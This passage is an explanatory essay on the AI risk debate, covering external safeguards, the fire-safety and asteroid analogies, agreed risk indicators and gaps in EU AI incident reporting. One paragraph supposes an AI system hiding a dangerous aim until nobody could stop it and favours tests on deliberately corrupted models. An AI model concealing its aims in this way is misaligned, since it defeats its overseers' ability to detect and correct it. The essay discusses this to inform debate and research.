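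Nielsen disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but they agree that safeguards inside a model are not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop phishing by improving email filters, and to screen orders for the materials of biological weapons. Nielsen compares this with fire safety, which relies on fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes rather than on matches that arsonists can't use. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these fire protections by 2014. The disagreement is mostly about whether such defences can arrive in time, which people can measure for each danger.

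In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that evidence would resolve the differences between the two camps. Five months later they reported that they had joined several efforts to agree on indicators that might do so. They were also working on a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence.

Such indicators depend on people reporting failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European Union's reporting duty has important limits and that incidents could go unreported. It cites two incidents that came to light late: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and the break-in at the Australian health portal in June. If companies don't report small failures, a run of years without large ones will look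 more reassuring than it should.

Some of the evidence could also come too late. If a system hid a dangerous aim until nobody could stop it, the disaster itself would be the evidence that Yudkowsky was right. Tests on deliberately corrupted models are therefore more useful than waiting to see what happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use an asteroid example. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, because they didn't know its exact path. Further measurements resolved the question, which counting the years since the last major impact could not have done. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions on a vast scale, is a risk of this kind, because the true chance may be zero and research could help to find out. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is real, but he would also judge it by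 its causes.
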